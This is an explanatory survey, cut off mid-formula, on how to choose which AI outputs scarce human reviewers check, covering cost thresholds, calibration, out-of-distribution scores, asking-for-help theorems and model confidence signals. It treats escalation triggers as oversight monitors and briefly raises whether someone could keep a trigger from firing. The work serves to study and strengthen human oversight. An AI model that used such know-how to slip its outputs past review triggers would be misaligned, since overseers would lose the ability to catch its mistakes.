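# Deciding which AI outputs people should review when reviewers are scarce and training data is thin

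## The problem: more machine outputs than people can check

In human review of AI output, a person checks what an AI system has produced before anyone relies on it. Organisations use it for program code, translations, loan decisions and answers to customers, and some laws require it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Naito points out in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) that this rule presumes reviewers can scrutinise what they approve.

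Naito writes the presumption as an inequality, V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the reviewer time each one takes, and C is the reviewer time available. Suppose a firm's AI system produces 10,000 outputs a day and each takes ten minutes to check. Checking them all would take about 1,670 hours a day, or about 240 people working seven hours each. A team of twelve can check 500. If 300 of the 10,000 outputs are wrong, the firm needs to get as many of them as possible into the 500 that the team checks.

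Software companies already face this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its output with AI. The number of proposed code changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that developers later reversed did not rise, so there was no obvious harm to the company, but reversals miss many kinds of defect.

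When reviewers cannot check every output, a rule has to select which ones they see. A trigger is a rule that uses a score and a threshold to decide whether a case goes to a person. Sending the case to a person instead of letting the model's output stand is called escalation. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to C.-K. Chow, who in 1957 studied classifiers that may decline to answer. Chow's rule rejects a case when the probability of the most likely answer falls below a threshold.

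A firm can use costs to set the threshold for human review. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) does this for language models that either act on a decision or pass it to a human. If the model has probability p of being right and a mistake costs c_w, letting the output stand costs (1 − p) × c_w on average. Escalating costs c_ℓ in reviewer time, so it is cheaper when p is below 1 − c_ℓ/c_w. If a mistake costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 75%.

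This rule needs a calibrated model, which is one whose stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. Of the answers such a model gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. If a model overstates its accuracy by ten points, a 75% threshold lets through answers with as little as a 65% chance of being right, and cases that a person should have seen go out unread. Engineers set or correct a threshold using a calibration set, a batch of cases whose right answers they know.

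The cost rule doesn't account for the number of reviewers, so on a bad day it may send 2,000 cases to a team that can read 500. The alternative is to start from the review budget, the number of cases reviewers can check in a given time, then rank the day's outputs by score and send the worst 500. As Gulati and Wunder (2026) note in *Auditing the Judge*, any rescaling of the score that keeps the order selects the same cases, so a badly calibrated score can still be a good trigger for review.

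### Four things a trigger might measure

The harder choice is whether the score should measure how unfamiliar the input is, how uncertain the model is, how likely the answer is to be wrong, or how much harm a wrong answer would do. People often treat these as the same thing.

An example from Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, shows that unfamiliar inputs, uncertain predictions and harmful mistakes don't always coincide. A classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs is given a photograph of an airplane. The photograph is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it comes from a different source or population than the training data. Yet the model may be quite confident, because it learned only the features that separate cats from dogs and the airplane may happen to have some of them. Either label would be wrong, but if the classifier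 is sorting someone's holiday pictures, the mistake does almost no harm. A trigger for unfamiliar inputs would send the airplane to a reviewer, a trigger for uncertainty might not, and a trigger for harmful mistakes would not.

Models can also make uncertain predictions on the kind of data they were trained on. Li and colleagues looked at photographs from ImageNet, a standard training collection, that show several objects at once. The models had been trained on ImageNet, but their predictions for these photographs were unusually uncertain because more than one label was correct.

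The four quantities overlap in ordinary use, but how much they overlap matters in practice. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) examines three language models' translations of 15,493 passages of Pali, the language of the Theravada Buddhist canon. Each passage got a novelty score, which rose with rare words and rare letter sequences and fell with stock formulas and similar passages elsewhere. The score measures novelty relative to the Pali corpus and is a stand-in for thin training data, which Metzger did not measure. A panel of three other models then judged a sample of the translations. Metzger estimates from their verdicts that 2.9% of all the translations contained a major error, meaning one that changed the meaning of the passage, and another 9.3% contained a minor one.

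Reviewing the most novel fifth of the passages would catch about 49% of the major errors, compared with 20% for a random fifth. But 76% of the translations in the most novel fifth had no errors, and half of the major errors were in passages that looked ordinary. Novelty is a much better guide to which passages are hard to translate than to whether a given translation is wrong.

Whether an output is wrong and how much harm it does are also separate questions. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that any measure that only counts mistakes ignores how harmful they are. Swapping a less harmful mistake near the top of the ranking with a more harmful one near the bottom leaves the measure unchanged. Apparent danger is different from actual harm. The test cases in Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a study of when coding agents should stop and ask, include commands that look alarming but do no damage,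 such as deleting a folder of downloaded code libraries.

The expected harm from a mistake may not be enough to decide which outputs people should review, because some mistakes are much easier to correct than others. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking answers by review value, which is the chance of error times its severity times how readily the available evidence would correct it, divided by the cost of review. They tested this on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with room to review 20%. Nearly all of the 144 answers selected for review were wrong, whether they were ranked by risk alone or by review value. But the evidence could directly correct about 102 of the wrong answers chosen by review value, compared with 43 of those chosen by risk alone. The researchers planted the errors and assigned the severities, so the size of the gain means little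 outside the test. Ranking by review value also left more of the severe errors unreviewed than ranking by risk alone did, because severe errors tended to be hard to correct.

### Three meanings of "coverage", and what a shift is

The literature on triggers uses "coverage" for three unrelated quantities, so readers can easily misread a paper by assuming the wrong one.

Training coverage is how much of a model's training data resembles an input or bears on its answer. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (Zhang, Gotti and colleagues, 2025) uses "coverage" in roughly this sense when it counts how often the phrases of a question occur in a model's training text. In *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which is about identifying molecules from laboratory measurements, and in Turan's work, coverage is instead the share of cases in which the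 model commits to an answer. "Automation rate" is a clearer name for that share, which is 95% for the firm with 500 reviews and 10,000 outputs. Conformal prediction is a method that returns a set of candidate answers instead of a single one, and set coverage is how often that set contains the right answer. People worry that a model can have a high automation rate on inputs with almost no training coverage.

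Distribution shift is a change between the data a system was trained or calibrated on and the data it receives in use. Li and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, where the inputs look different but the correct labels stay the same (such as scans from another hospital's machine), from semantic shift, where the inputs include kinds of things the model has no label for, like the airplane. Either can make a threshold that worked on last month's cases unreliable.

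### From a good score to mistakes caught

If the firm picks its 500 cases at random, 3% of them, or 15, will be wrong. The capture rate, the share of all the model's mistakes that get sent to review, is then 5%.

How much better a trigger does depends on how well its score ranks mistakes. Researchers usually report this as AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the score ranks a random mistake above a random correct case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Getting from an AUROC to a number of mistakes takes an assumption about how the scores spread out. The simplest is that the scores of correct outputs and of wrong outputs both follow normal curves of the same width, with the wrong ones shifted upward by δ standard deviations. The difference between one random wrong score and one random correct score then has mean δ and standard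 deviation √2, and the chance that it is positive is

AUROC = Φ(δ/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.60 corresponds to a gap δ of 0.36 standard deviations, and 0.76 to a gap of 1.00.

The firm now needs the cut-off t that sends exactly 500 outputs to review:

9,700 × [1 − Φ(t)] + 300 × [1 − Φ(t − δ)] = 500.

For an AUROC of 0.60, the solution is a cut-off of t = 1.659, and 4.86% of the correct outputs (471) and 9.67% of the wrong ones (29) fall above it. For an AUROC of 0.76, the cut-off is 1.705, and 4.41% of the correct outputs (428) and 24.0% of the wrong ones (72) fall above it.

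Reviewers still have to notice the mistakes in their pile, so the last step is to multiply by their detection rate. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) leaves this factor out by assuming that reviewers are always right. The last column below uses an illustrative detection rate of two in three.

| How the firm picks its 500 cases | Mistakes among them | Capture rate | Mistakes noticed |
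| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 15 | 5% | 10 |
| Trigger with AUROC 0.60 | 29 | 10% | 19 |
| Trigger with AUROC 0.76 | 72 | 24% | 48 |
| Perfect trigger | 300 | 100% | 200 |

Both middle rows are realistic. Zhang and colleagues got an AUROC of about 0.6 from phrase counts when a model answered general-knowledge questions. *B-CARE* (2026) compares two scores for finding mistakes in stance classification (judging whether a text is for or against something), which averaged 0.760 and 0.761.

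A score can rank mistakes correctly three times out of four and still have a capture rate of only 24%. Gulati and Wunder prove that, for a given share of mistakes, AUROC is a rescaled average of the capture rate over every possible budget, from reviewing nothing to reviewing everything. The firm's better trigger has an AUROC of 0.75, but that average gives a budget of 80% as much weight as a budget of 5%, and the firm can review only 5% of outputs. The firm would need an AUROC of about 0.90 to get half of the mistakes into its 500 reviews.

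Real scores may not follow the normal curves at the extreme end of the ranking, which is the only part a small budget covers. Gulati and Wunder compared two scores on maths answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. One was the model's confidence when asked to judge its own answer, and the other came from a classifier trained on the model's internal activity. Their AUROCs were 0.873 and 0.858, too close to tell apart. By the formula above, they should have captured about 35% and 33% of the mistakes at a 5% budget, but they captured 31% and 40%. When the budget is known, it is better to measure the capture rate at that budget and treat the conversion from AUROC as a rough guide.

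The capture rate also depends on how common mistakes are. With an AUROC of 0.76 and a 10% budget, the formula gives 37% if 3% of outputs are wrong and about 28% if 20% are. In *B-CARE*, the two scores captured about 26% at that budget. In an extreme case from Gulati and Wunder, Llama 3.1 8B got 49% of answers wrong on a harder set of maths problems. At a 5% budget, the trained classifier captured only 10.1% of the mistakes, but it could hardly have captured more, because nearly every answer it flagged was wrong.

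### Four views of what to send

Four views on how the firm should use its 500 reviews have serious support. On the training-coverage view, people should review the inputs for which the model had little relevant training data, because its answers there are likely to be unreliable. On the confidence view, they should review the answers in which the model has low confidence, with a threshold that conformal methods set using labelled cases. Supporters of learning to defer would train a rule that assigns each case to the model or to a person, whichever is more likely to be right. On the stakes view, people should review the cases where a mistake could do the most harm, however confident the model is.

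They differ on five questions. Does thin training data predict mistakes well enough to justify using scarce reviews on those cases? Does a threshold still work after the inputs change? What happens when a trigger sends reviewers more cases than they can handle? How many of the mistakes they are shown do reviewers notice? Can someone who wants an output to avoid review keep the trigger from firing?

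## The case for sending people the inputs least like the training data

On the training-coverage view, an input unlike anything in the training data should go to a reviewer however confident the model is. Developers test a model on data that resembles its training data, so they have no evidence of how accurate it is on other kinds of input. The model's confidence comes from the same training, so it can be high even when the answer is little better than a guess.

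*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that identifies bacteria from their DNA, which could help doctors diagnose infections such as sepsis. The classifier can only name bacteria in its training data, but by estimates the paper cites, 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria that nobody has identified yet. It would label a sequence from one of these as a known bacterium, possibly with such high confidence that a confidence threshold would not flag the mistake for review.

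Language models fail in a similar way. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) describe a model trained to summarise BBC news articles. When researchers gave it CNN articles, it commonly produced the summary "All images are copyrighted". Hofmann and colleagues distinguish uncertainty caused by noise in the data from uncertainty caused by a lack of training data. More data can remove only the second kind. This gives supporters another argument for sending reviewers unfamiliar cases, because each answer also gives developers a correct example where they had none.

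All of this needs a score for how unfamiliar an input is, and the most obvious score failed badly.

### Likelihood, and the paradox it ran into

The obvious score is the probability of the input itself. Engineers train a density model, which learns from the inputs alone, without labels, how probable each possible input is. Christopher Bishop suggested in 1994 that a low probability p(x) could mark an input x as novel. For a DNA sequence, or an image read pixel by pixel, the density model predicts each element from the ones before it, and the logarithms add up:

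log p(x) = Σ log p(x_d | x_1, …, x_{d−1}).

A low total should mean that the training data contained little like x.

Papers on this problem use AUROC to measure how well a score ranks unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones, which is a different task from finding mistakes.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) addresses a problem that they and others had reported shortly before. Glow, a density model trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of things like frogs, horses and ships), gave higher likelihoods to SVHN (photographs of house numbers) than to CIFAR-10's own photographs. Ren and colleagues got the same result with another density model, PixelCNN++. Its AUROC was 0.095, which means the house number got a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 photograph in more than nine of ten random pairs. If a firm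 sent people the least likely images, they would review ordinary photographs while the house numbers went through unreviewed.

### Why the densest point is atypical

The result looks like a fault in the neural networks, but ordinary probability can produce it too. Take a list of d numbers, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The density at a point x is

p(x) = (2π)^(−d/2) × exp(−‖x‖²/2),

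where ‖x‖ is the distance from the centre. The density is highest at the centre. But the squared distance is a sum of d squares that average 1 each, so it averages d, and a typical sample lies about √d from the centre. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes d = 3,072. At that size nearly all samples lie within two units of 55.4.

The density at the centre is e^1536, or about 10^667, times the density at that distance. Samples still almost never land near the centre, because the region around it has so little volume. A ball of half the radius has 2^3072, or about 10^925, times less volume, which outweighs the higher density. The chance that a sample falls in this inner ball is less than one in 10^257. Nearly all the samples lie in a thin shell around the centre.

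Nalisnick and colleagues illustrate this with a distribution centred on a plain grey image. That image is the densest point, yet no sample looks like it. They suspected that real density models behave the same way. A density model of clothing pictures assigned an all-black image the highest density of any that researchers tried, but they never saw the model generate one.

Unfamiliar data can get a higher likelihood than the training data even in one dimension. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, suppose the training data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the unfamiliar data have the same mean and a much smaller standard deviation ε. The average log-likelihood is −½ log 2π − ½ for the training data and −½ log 2π − ε²/2 for the unfamiliar data, which is higher. The house numbers seem to fit this description,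 with roughly the same average as CIFAR-10 and less variation.

Zhang and Wischik's conclusion is a problem for anyone who wants to use density to measure training coverage, because a density model can give a high score where there are no training examples.

### The repairs of 2019

Researchers proposed several fixes for familiarity scores in 2019. The image models they tested are long out of date and the work is mostly of historical interest, but it established what these scores have to correct for.

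Nalisnick and colleagues' repair follows from the thin shell. If familiar inputs have a characteristic likelihood, then a likelihood far above it is as suspicious as one far below. Their test takes a batch of M inputs and compares its average with the average H over the training data. It flags the batch when

| (1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − H | > ε.

They set the threshold ε by drawing many batches from familiar data held back from training. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, with false alarms on about 1% of familiar batches. The test is better suited to detecting a sudden change in everything a firm receives than to a review queue, where one strange case may arrive among hundreds of ordinary ones. It also fails when unfamiliar inputs have the likelihood typical of familiar ones. With a PixelCNN model trained on clothing pictures,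 it flagged only about 1% of batches from a collection of images of letters, even with 25 images in each batch.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, found that likelihood mostly tracked how simple an image was. They took images of random noise and averaged the pixels over larger and larger blocks, and the likelihood rose steadily as the pictures became plainer. Their repair subtracts a measure of complexity:

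S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x),

where L(x) is the size of the image after lossless compression, and both terms are in bits per dimension. A high score means that a general-purpose compressor needs fewer bits for the image than the density model does, so whatever the density model learned about its training data is of no help with this image. For the house numbers, the correction raised Glow's AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950. It did much less for CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs similar to CIFAR-10 but with a hundred categories. The AUROC there was 0.736 with Glow and 0.535 with PixelCNN++, which is close to guessing.

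Ren and colleagues tested a likelihood ratio on the bacteria problem. Their density model learned from DNA fragments of ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and they asked whether it could spot fragments of sixty classes discovered after 2016. Raw likelihood scored an AUROC of only 0.626. It depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a fragment, which varies a great deal among bacteria and says little about whether a given fragment is new. So they trained a second density model on the same fragments after randomly changing some of the letters, typically 10% to 20%. That destroyed most of the meaningful patterns and left the general background. The score is the ratio of the two likelihoods,

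LLR(x) = log [p(x) / p₀(x)],

in which the background roughly cancels out. A low ratio marks a fragment as unfamiliar. The AUROC rose to 0.755 for the bacteria, and to 0.931 for the house numbers.

The bacteria result is decent evidence for choosing inputs by training coverage rather than confidence, at least for finding inputs from new classes. An ordinary classifier's confidence scored 0.634, and averaging the predictions of twenty classifiers scored 0.695. But the likelihood ratio was weakest on bacteria genetically close to the known ones.

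Zhang and Wischik show that the complexity correction and Ren and colleagues' ratio are versions of one test. Both compare the probability of an input under the familiar distribution with its probability under some other distribution. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test does better than the ratio of these two probabilities when both distributions are known. But nobody knows the distribution of future unfamiliar inputs, so researchers have to choose a stand-in, such as scrambled training data or the output of a file compressor. A trigger built around one stand-in may miss other kinds of novelty.

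### Distance in a model's internal features

Later methods mostly measure distance instead of density. As a neural network processes an input, it turns it into a vector, a list of numbers called an embedding, and inputs that the network treats alike tend to end up close together. To score how far a new input is from the training data, engineers first run a large sample of training inputs through the network. They record the vector z for each and compute the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the vectors vary in each direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new input is then

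d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

The matrix Σ⁻¹ rescales each direction by how much the training data vary along it. Suppose the training vectors have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, with no correlation between them. A point five units from the mean along the first axis is half a standard deviation away, so d² is 0.25. A point five units from the mean along the second axis is five standard deviations away, so d² is 25. For a classifier, engineers often compute a separate mean for each class and use the distance to the nearest mean.

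The rescaling can matter a great deal. *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) embedded 10,000 harmless prompts as vectors of 1,024 numbers. Their distances from the mean closely matched the thin shell that the Gaussian example predicts. The paper then added 2,000 toxic texts. Plain distance from the mean separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.733, and Mahalanobis distance with 0.944. This shows that embeddings can separate kinds of text that a density model might confuse, but the goal was to block harmful prompts, so the experiment didn't test whether a model had enough training data.

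Mahalanobis distance isn't reliable everywhere. It scored 0.525, barely better than guessing, on the bacteria data from Ren and colleagues. They suggest that the new classes of bacteria were too mixed in with the known ones on the family tree, whereas the image collections that it separates well are quite distinct.

Text raises another difficulty, because a network produces a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) and the usual method averages these vectors. Hofmann and colleagues give a small example in which every familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), and every unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to roughly (0, 0), so the distance between averages can't distinguish them. Their method, AP-OOD, learns several directions in which to compare texts, and gives more weight to the tokens that matter for each direction.

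Nearest-neighbour scores measure the distance from the new vector to the closest training vector instead of to the mean. Some use the k-th closest, so that a single stray example can't make an input look familiar. These scores require no assumption about the shape of the training data. If the training data form two separate clusters, their mean lies in the empty space between them, and an input there would have a small Mahalanobis distance even though it is far from every training example. A nearest-neighbour score would correctly be high. However, engineers have to store the training vectors and search them for every new input.

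### Perplexity and phrase counts

Perplexity is cheaper, since it needs no training data at all. It measures how surprising a language model finds a text. For an output of T tokens y_1, …, y_T written in response to an input x, it is

PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}) ).

If a model gives each token in a text a probability of one half, its perplexity on that text is 2. Supporters of sending people the inputs least like the training data can use perplexity as a rough sign of unfamiliarity, but when the text is the model's own output, perplexity measures the model's confidence.

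Hofmann and colleagues compared these scores on two models. One was a summariser trained on BBC articles, which they tested on other news, Reddit posts and casual dialogues. The other was an English-to-French translator, which they tested on material such as legal and medical texts, film subtitles and other news. These are the average AUROCs for telling unfamiliar texts from familiar ones:

| Score | Summariser | Translator |
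| --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity of the output | 0.638 | 0.723 |
| Nearest neighbours, input vectors | 0.804 | 0.710 |
| Mahalanobis distance, input vectors | 0.884 | 0.710 |
| AP-OOD, input vectors | 0.989 | 0.748 |

On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the summariser's perplexity scored 0.417, worse than guessing. The model was usually more confident on the unfamiliar articles than on the familiar ones, which may be partly because a stock sentence about copyright is easy to predict. Of these results, this most strongly supports the claim that confidence means little where training data are thin. The translator results are a reason for caution, because perplexity did about as well there as the two standard distances, and no method did really well. Hofmann and colleagues' explanation is that a sentence has few correct translations but an article has many good summaries, so a translator's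 uncertainty less often reflects a harmless choice between good outputs.

Even a strong detector can fill reviewers' time with false alarms. With a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar articles, AP-OOD let through 4.67% of the unfamiliar ones, compared with 27.84% for the best earlier method. But the same threshold also flags 5% of the familiar articles. At that rate, a firm with 10,000 mostly familiar outputs a day would get about 500 false alarms, which is as many cases as its team can read.

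A more basic problem is that the distance methods need statistics about the training data, which are hard to get for large language models. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* that developers often keep the data secret, that computing statistics over all of it would take too much computation, and that a small sample could easily be biased. They instead derive a substitute for the mean training vector from the weights of the model's last layer. Hofmann and colleagues add that when developers train a model in several phases on different data, it isn't clear which distribution counts as familiar.

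For developers who do have the training text, the most direct method is to break a question into phrases and count how often each one occurs in the corpus. Scanning trillions of words for each phrase would take far too long, so they build an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Take the six-word corpus "to be or not to be". In sorted order, the texts that start at each word are "be", "be or not to be", "not to be", "or not to be", "to be" and "to be or not to be", so the array is 6, 2, 4, 3, 5, 1. Sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other. The texts at the last two positions in the array start with "to be", so the phrase occurs twice. A computer can find the first and last occurrences in the array by repeatedly halving the part it has to search, which takes about 40 steps each for a corpus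 of a trillion words.

For a large language model, phrase counts are the only one of these scores that measures the real training data. But they match only exact wording. A fact that appears in the corpus a thousand times in other words gets a count of zero, and a common phrase gets a high count even if none of the passages containing it is relevant to the question. Zhang and colleagues used counts of this kind.

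### A proof that asking for help can work

Detection experiments show only that a score can find unfamiliar inputs. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, under stated conditions, sending those inputs to a person can keep a system safe.

In their model an agent receives T inputs, one after another. For each input x_t it either takes an action y_t or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Write π(x) for the mentor's action on input x, and μ_t(x, y) for the probability that action y on input x avoids catastrophe, which here means any harm that nobody can repair. The chance of getting through all T inputs safely is the product of these probabilities. The agent's regret is how far it falls short of the mentor:

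R_T = ∏ μ_t(x_t, π(x_t)) − ∏ μ_t(x_t, y_t).

If the mentor has a 0.99 probability of getting through safely and the agent has a 0.90 probability, the regret is 0.09. The agent never observes these probabilities, so it learns only from the mentor's answers. As T grows, a good agent's regret and the share of inputs on which it asks the mentor should both go to zero.

None of this is possible unless the mentor's answer to one input is some guide to others. The assumption that makes it one is called local generalization. For some constant L and all inputs x and x′,

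| μ_t(x, π(x)) − μ_t(x, π(x′)) | ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖.

The left side is the difference in safety on x between the mentor's action for x and the mentor's action for x′. If L is 0.1 and the two inputs are 0.01 apart, taking the mentor's action for x′ on x adds at most 0.001 to the chance of catastrophe.

That assumption alone isn't enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if an agent asks its mentor about a vanishing share of its inputs, its worst-case regret goes to 1, meaning that in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the range of inputs into many small sections and picks the safe action in each one independently, so the mentor's answer in one section doesn't help the agent in any other.

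Suppose there are a million inputs and 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 times. The agent asks nothing in at least 9,000 sections and can only guess there, so it acts wrongly on about 450,000 inputs. Local generalization keeps the risk from each wrong action low, at an average of 1 in 40,000. But with 450,000 wrong actions, the agent has only about one chance in 77,000 of avoiding catastrophe.

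No real mentor behaves so erratically, and the positive theorem rules such mentors out. It requires that the mentor's rule belong to a class that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn. A class is simple enough if its VC dimension is finite and the inputs are spread out, so that no small region gets far more than its share. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class contains a rule for every possible pattern of answers. It is 1 for rules of the form "operate if the measurement is above some cut-off". A class also qualifies if its Littlestone dimension is finite, which is a stricter condition but works even if an adversary picks the inputs.

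The algorithm keeps a weight for every candidate rule. It asks the mentor about a few inputs at random and lowers the weights of the rules that disagreed with the mentor. On other inputs, it picks a rule according to the weights and checks the action that the rule proposes. To do this, it looks at the earlier inputs it asked about because they were unfamiliar, and finds the nearest one for which the mentor gave that same action. If that input is too far away, the algorithm asks the mentor. The weights keep the number of wrong actions small, and the distance check limits the harm that each one can do.

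When each input is described by n numbers, the regret shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)), ignoring a logarithmic factor, and the share of inputs on which the agent asks for help also goes to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to agents whose actions affect the situations they face later and that must do useful work as well as avoid disaster.

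Both theorems get much weaker as n grows. In the 2025 version, the bound on the asking rate falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)). Cutting it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many inputs when n is 1, and 10^22 times as many when n is 10. Ganguly and colleagues' embeddings had 1,024 dimensions. So although the theorems show that an agent can become both safe and self-sufficient, they give no useful estimate of how many reviews a firm would need.

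Sending people the least familiar inputs may work better in practice than worst-case bounds suggest. Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, studied a question-answering system that starts with no knowledge and stores each answer it gets from an expert. Their cautious method draws the smallest convex region around all the questions that received a given answer. It reuses that answer for new questions inside the region and calls the expert for questions outside every region. If the true regions are convex, it never gives a wrong answer. Its total cost grows at most in proportion to (log T)^d, where T is the number of questions and d is the number of dimensions. For a million questions, log T is about 14, so with d = 10 the bound comes to more than 10^11. That is far more than the number of questions, so the bound gives no useful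 guarantee. Yet in their tests on real question-answering data, embeddings with more dimensions lowered the total cost. They also had to assume that questions arrive at random, because in their setting someone who picks the questions to cause trouble can force the system either to keep calling the expert or to keep making mistakes.

A firm could avoid the cost of reviewers by having the system refuse unfamiliar inputs. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) examines an agent that has no mentor and can only act or do nothing. Doing nothing is safe but teaches the agent nothing. Liaw and Plaut prove that always acting on the first input can lead to an infinite expected loss if extreme inputs are common enough and the harm grows with distance from the familiar. They also prove that when every input is far from the familiar, no algorithm can learn which ones were safe to act on without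 risking disaster, so the best it can do is refuse them all. An agent with a mentor avoids this dilemma because it can learn the right action without trying the wrong one.

### What the proof demands of the distance measure

Whether local generalization holds depends on the distance measure as well as on the world. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer, so a doctor's answer for one is a good guide to the other. If the risk jumped sharply above 3 mm, a measure that compared only sizes would treat two very different cases as close, and the agent would copy the wrong answer without asking. A suitable measure would have to place them far apart.

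The agent can work without being given L or the encoding. It only needs the distance from a new input to the nearest relevant one that the mentor has answered. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that an OOD detector could supply this distance, which would let a firm use one of the scores above. But the detection experiments only test whether a score separates one collection of inputs from another. None of them tests the inequality, which concerns whether close inputs call for the same action. Suppose two questions about a medicine are identical except that one gives the dose as 5 mg and the other as 50 mg. Many text embeddings would probably place them close together. If one dose is safe and the other is deadly, the questions need different answers and the guarantee fails.

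The theorems also define "familiar" differently from most supporters of the training-coverage view. An input is familiar if it is close to one the mentor has already answered, no matter how much similar text was in the model's training data. A firm that wanted the guarantee would have to measure distance from its own record of reviewed cases. That record starts out empty, so reviewers would have the most work at the beginning.

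## The case for sending people the answers the model is unsure of

On the confidence view, people should review the answers that are likely to be wrong, whether or not the input is familiar. Models often get unfamiliar inputs right, as they did with three quarters of the most novel Pali passages in Metzger's study. Supporters of this view would therefore rather base the choice on signals from the model's attempt at the question than on how unfamiliar the input is.

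There is some evidence that these signals contain information that the question alone does not. *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained a simple classifier to predict whether models would answer trivia questions correctly, using their internal activity as they read each question, before they had written anything. A classifier without access to this activity did slightly better on trivia, but the one with access did better on every other set of questions except a collection of grade-school maths problems.

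### Four signals of doubt

A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, so the average log-probability of an answer's tokens is a ready-made confidence score. It equals the logarithm of perplexity with the sign reversed. Which tokens are included in the average matters a lot. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) scored 10,705 answers from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, nearly all of them to questions about a passage that contained the answer. The AUROC for finding mistakes was 0.80 when the average covered only the answer, and 0.64 when it covered the whole output, including formatting and a longer explanation.

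Token probabilities also measure how likely the model was to choose a particular wording, which isn't quite the same as how likely the answer is to be true. If a model gives "Paris" and "the city of Paris" a probability of one half each, it will always name Paris, but the probability of either wording makes the answer look uncertain.

Agreement between repeated samples avoids this problem. Engineers put the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in how it picks tokens, and group the answers by meaning. If a share p_k of the answers falls in group k, their semantic entropy is

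H = −Σ p_k log p_k.

If all ten answers name the same city, H is 0. If seven name one city, two name another and one names a third, H is about 0.80. Ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one, and agreement can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

The easiest signal to get is stated confidence, which comes from asking the model how sure it is. This works with any model, but the reply can depend more on the wording of the request than on the answer. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares three ways of asking five small models for their confidence. The models gave a number from 0 to 100, picked one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and chose whether to answer or pass, with one point for a right answer and a loss of two for a wrong one. The rank correlations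 between pairs of these replies were only −0.07, 0.13 and 0.25. About 87% of the numbers were 90 or higher. Under the scoring in the third request, answering gives the better expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, so a model that is 90% sure should never pass, but the models passed on 27% of the questions where they had given a number of 90 or higher.

Larger models are better at judging how likely their answers are to be right, but not reliably. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of being right and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and someone who guesses at random and honestly reports 25% confidence scores 0.1875.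 Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103, about the same as a human tester with internet access, but five of the fifteen models scored worse than the random guesser. Developers have since replaced these models, and training can discourage a new model from expressing doubt, so a firm would have to test whichever model it uses.

The last signal comes from a probe, a small classifier that engineers train on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Alves and Vermeersch took the 2,304 activations at the last token of each answer, rescaled them into a vector z, and fitted

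p̂ = σ(w·z + b),

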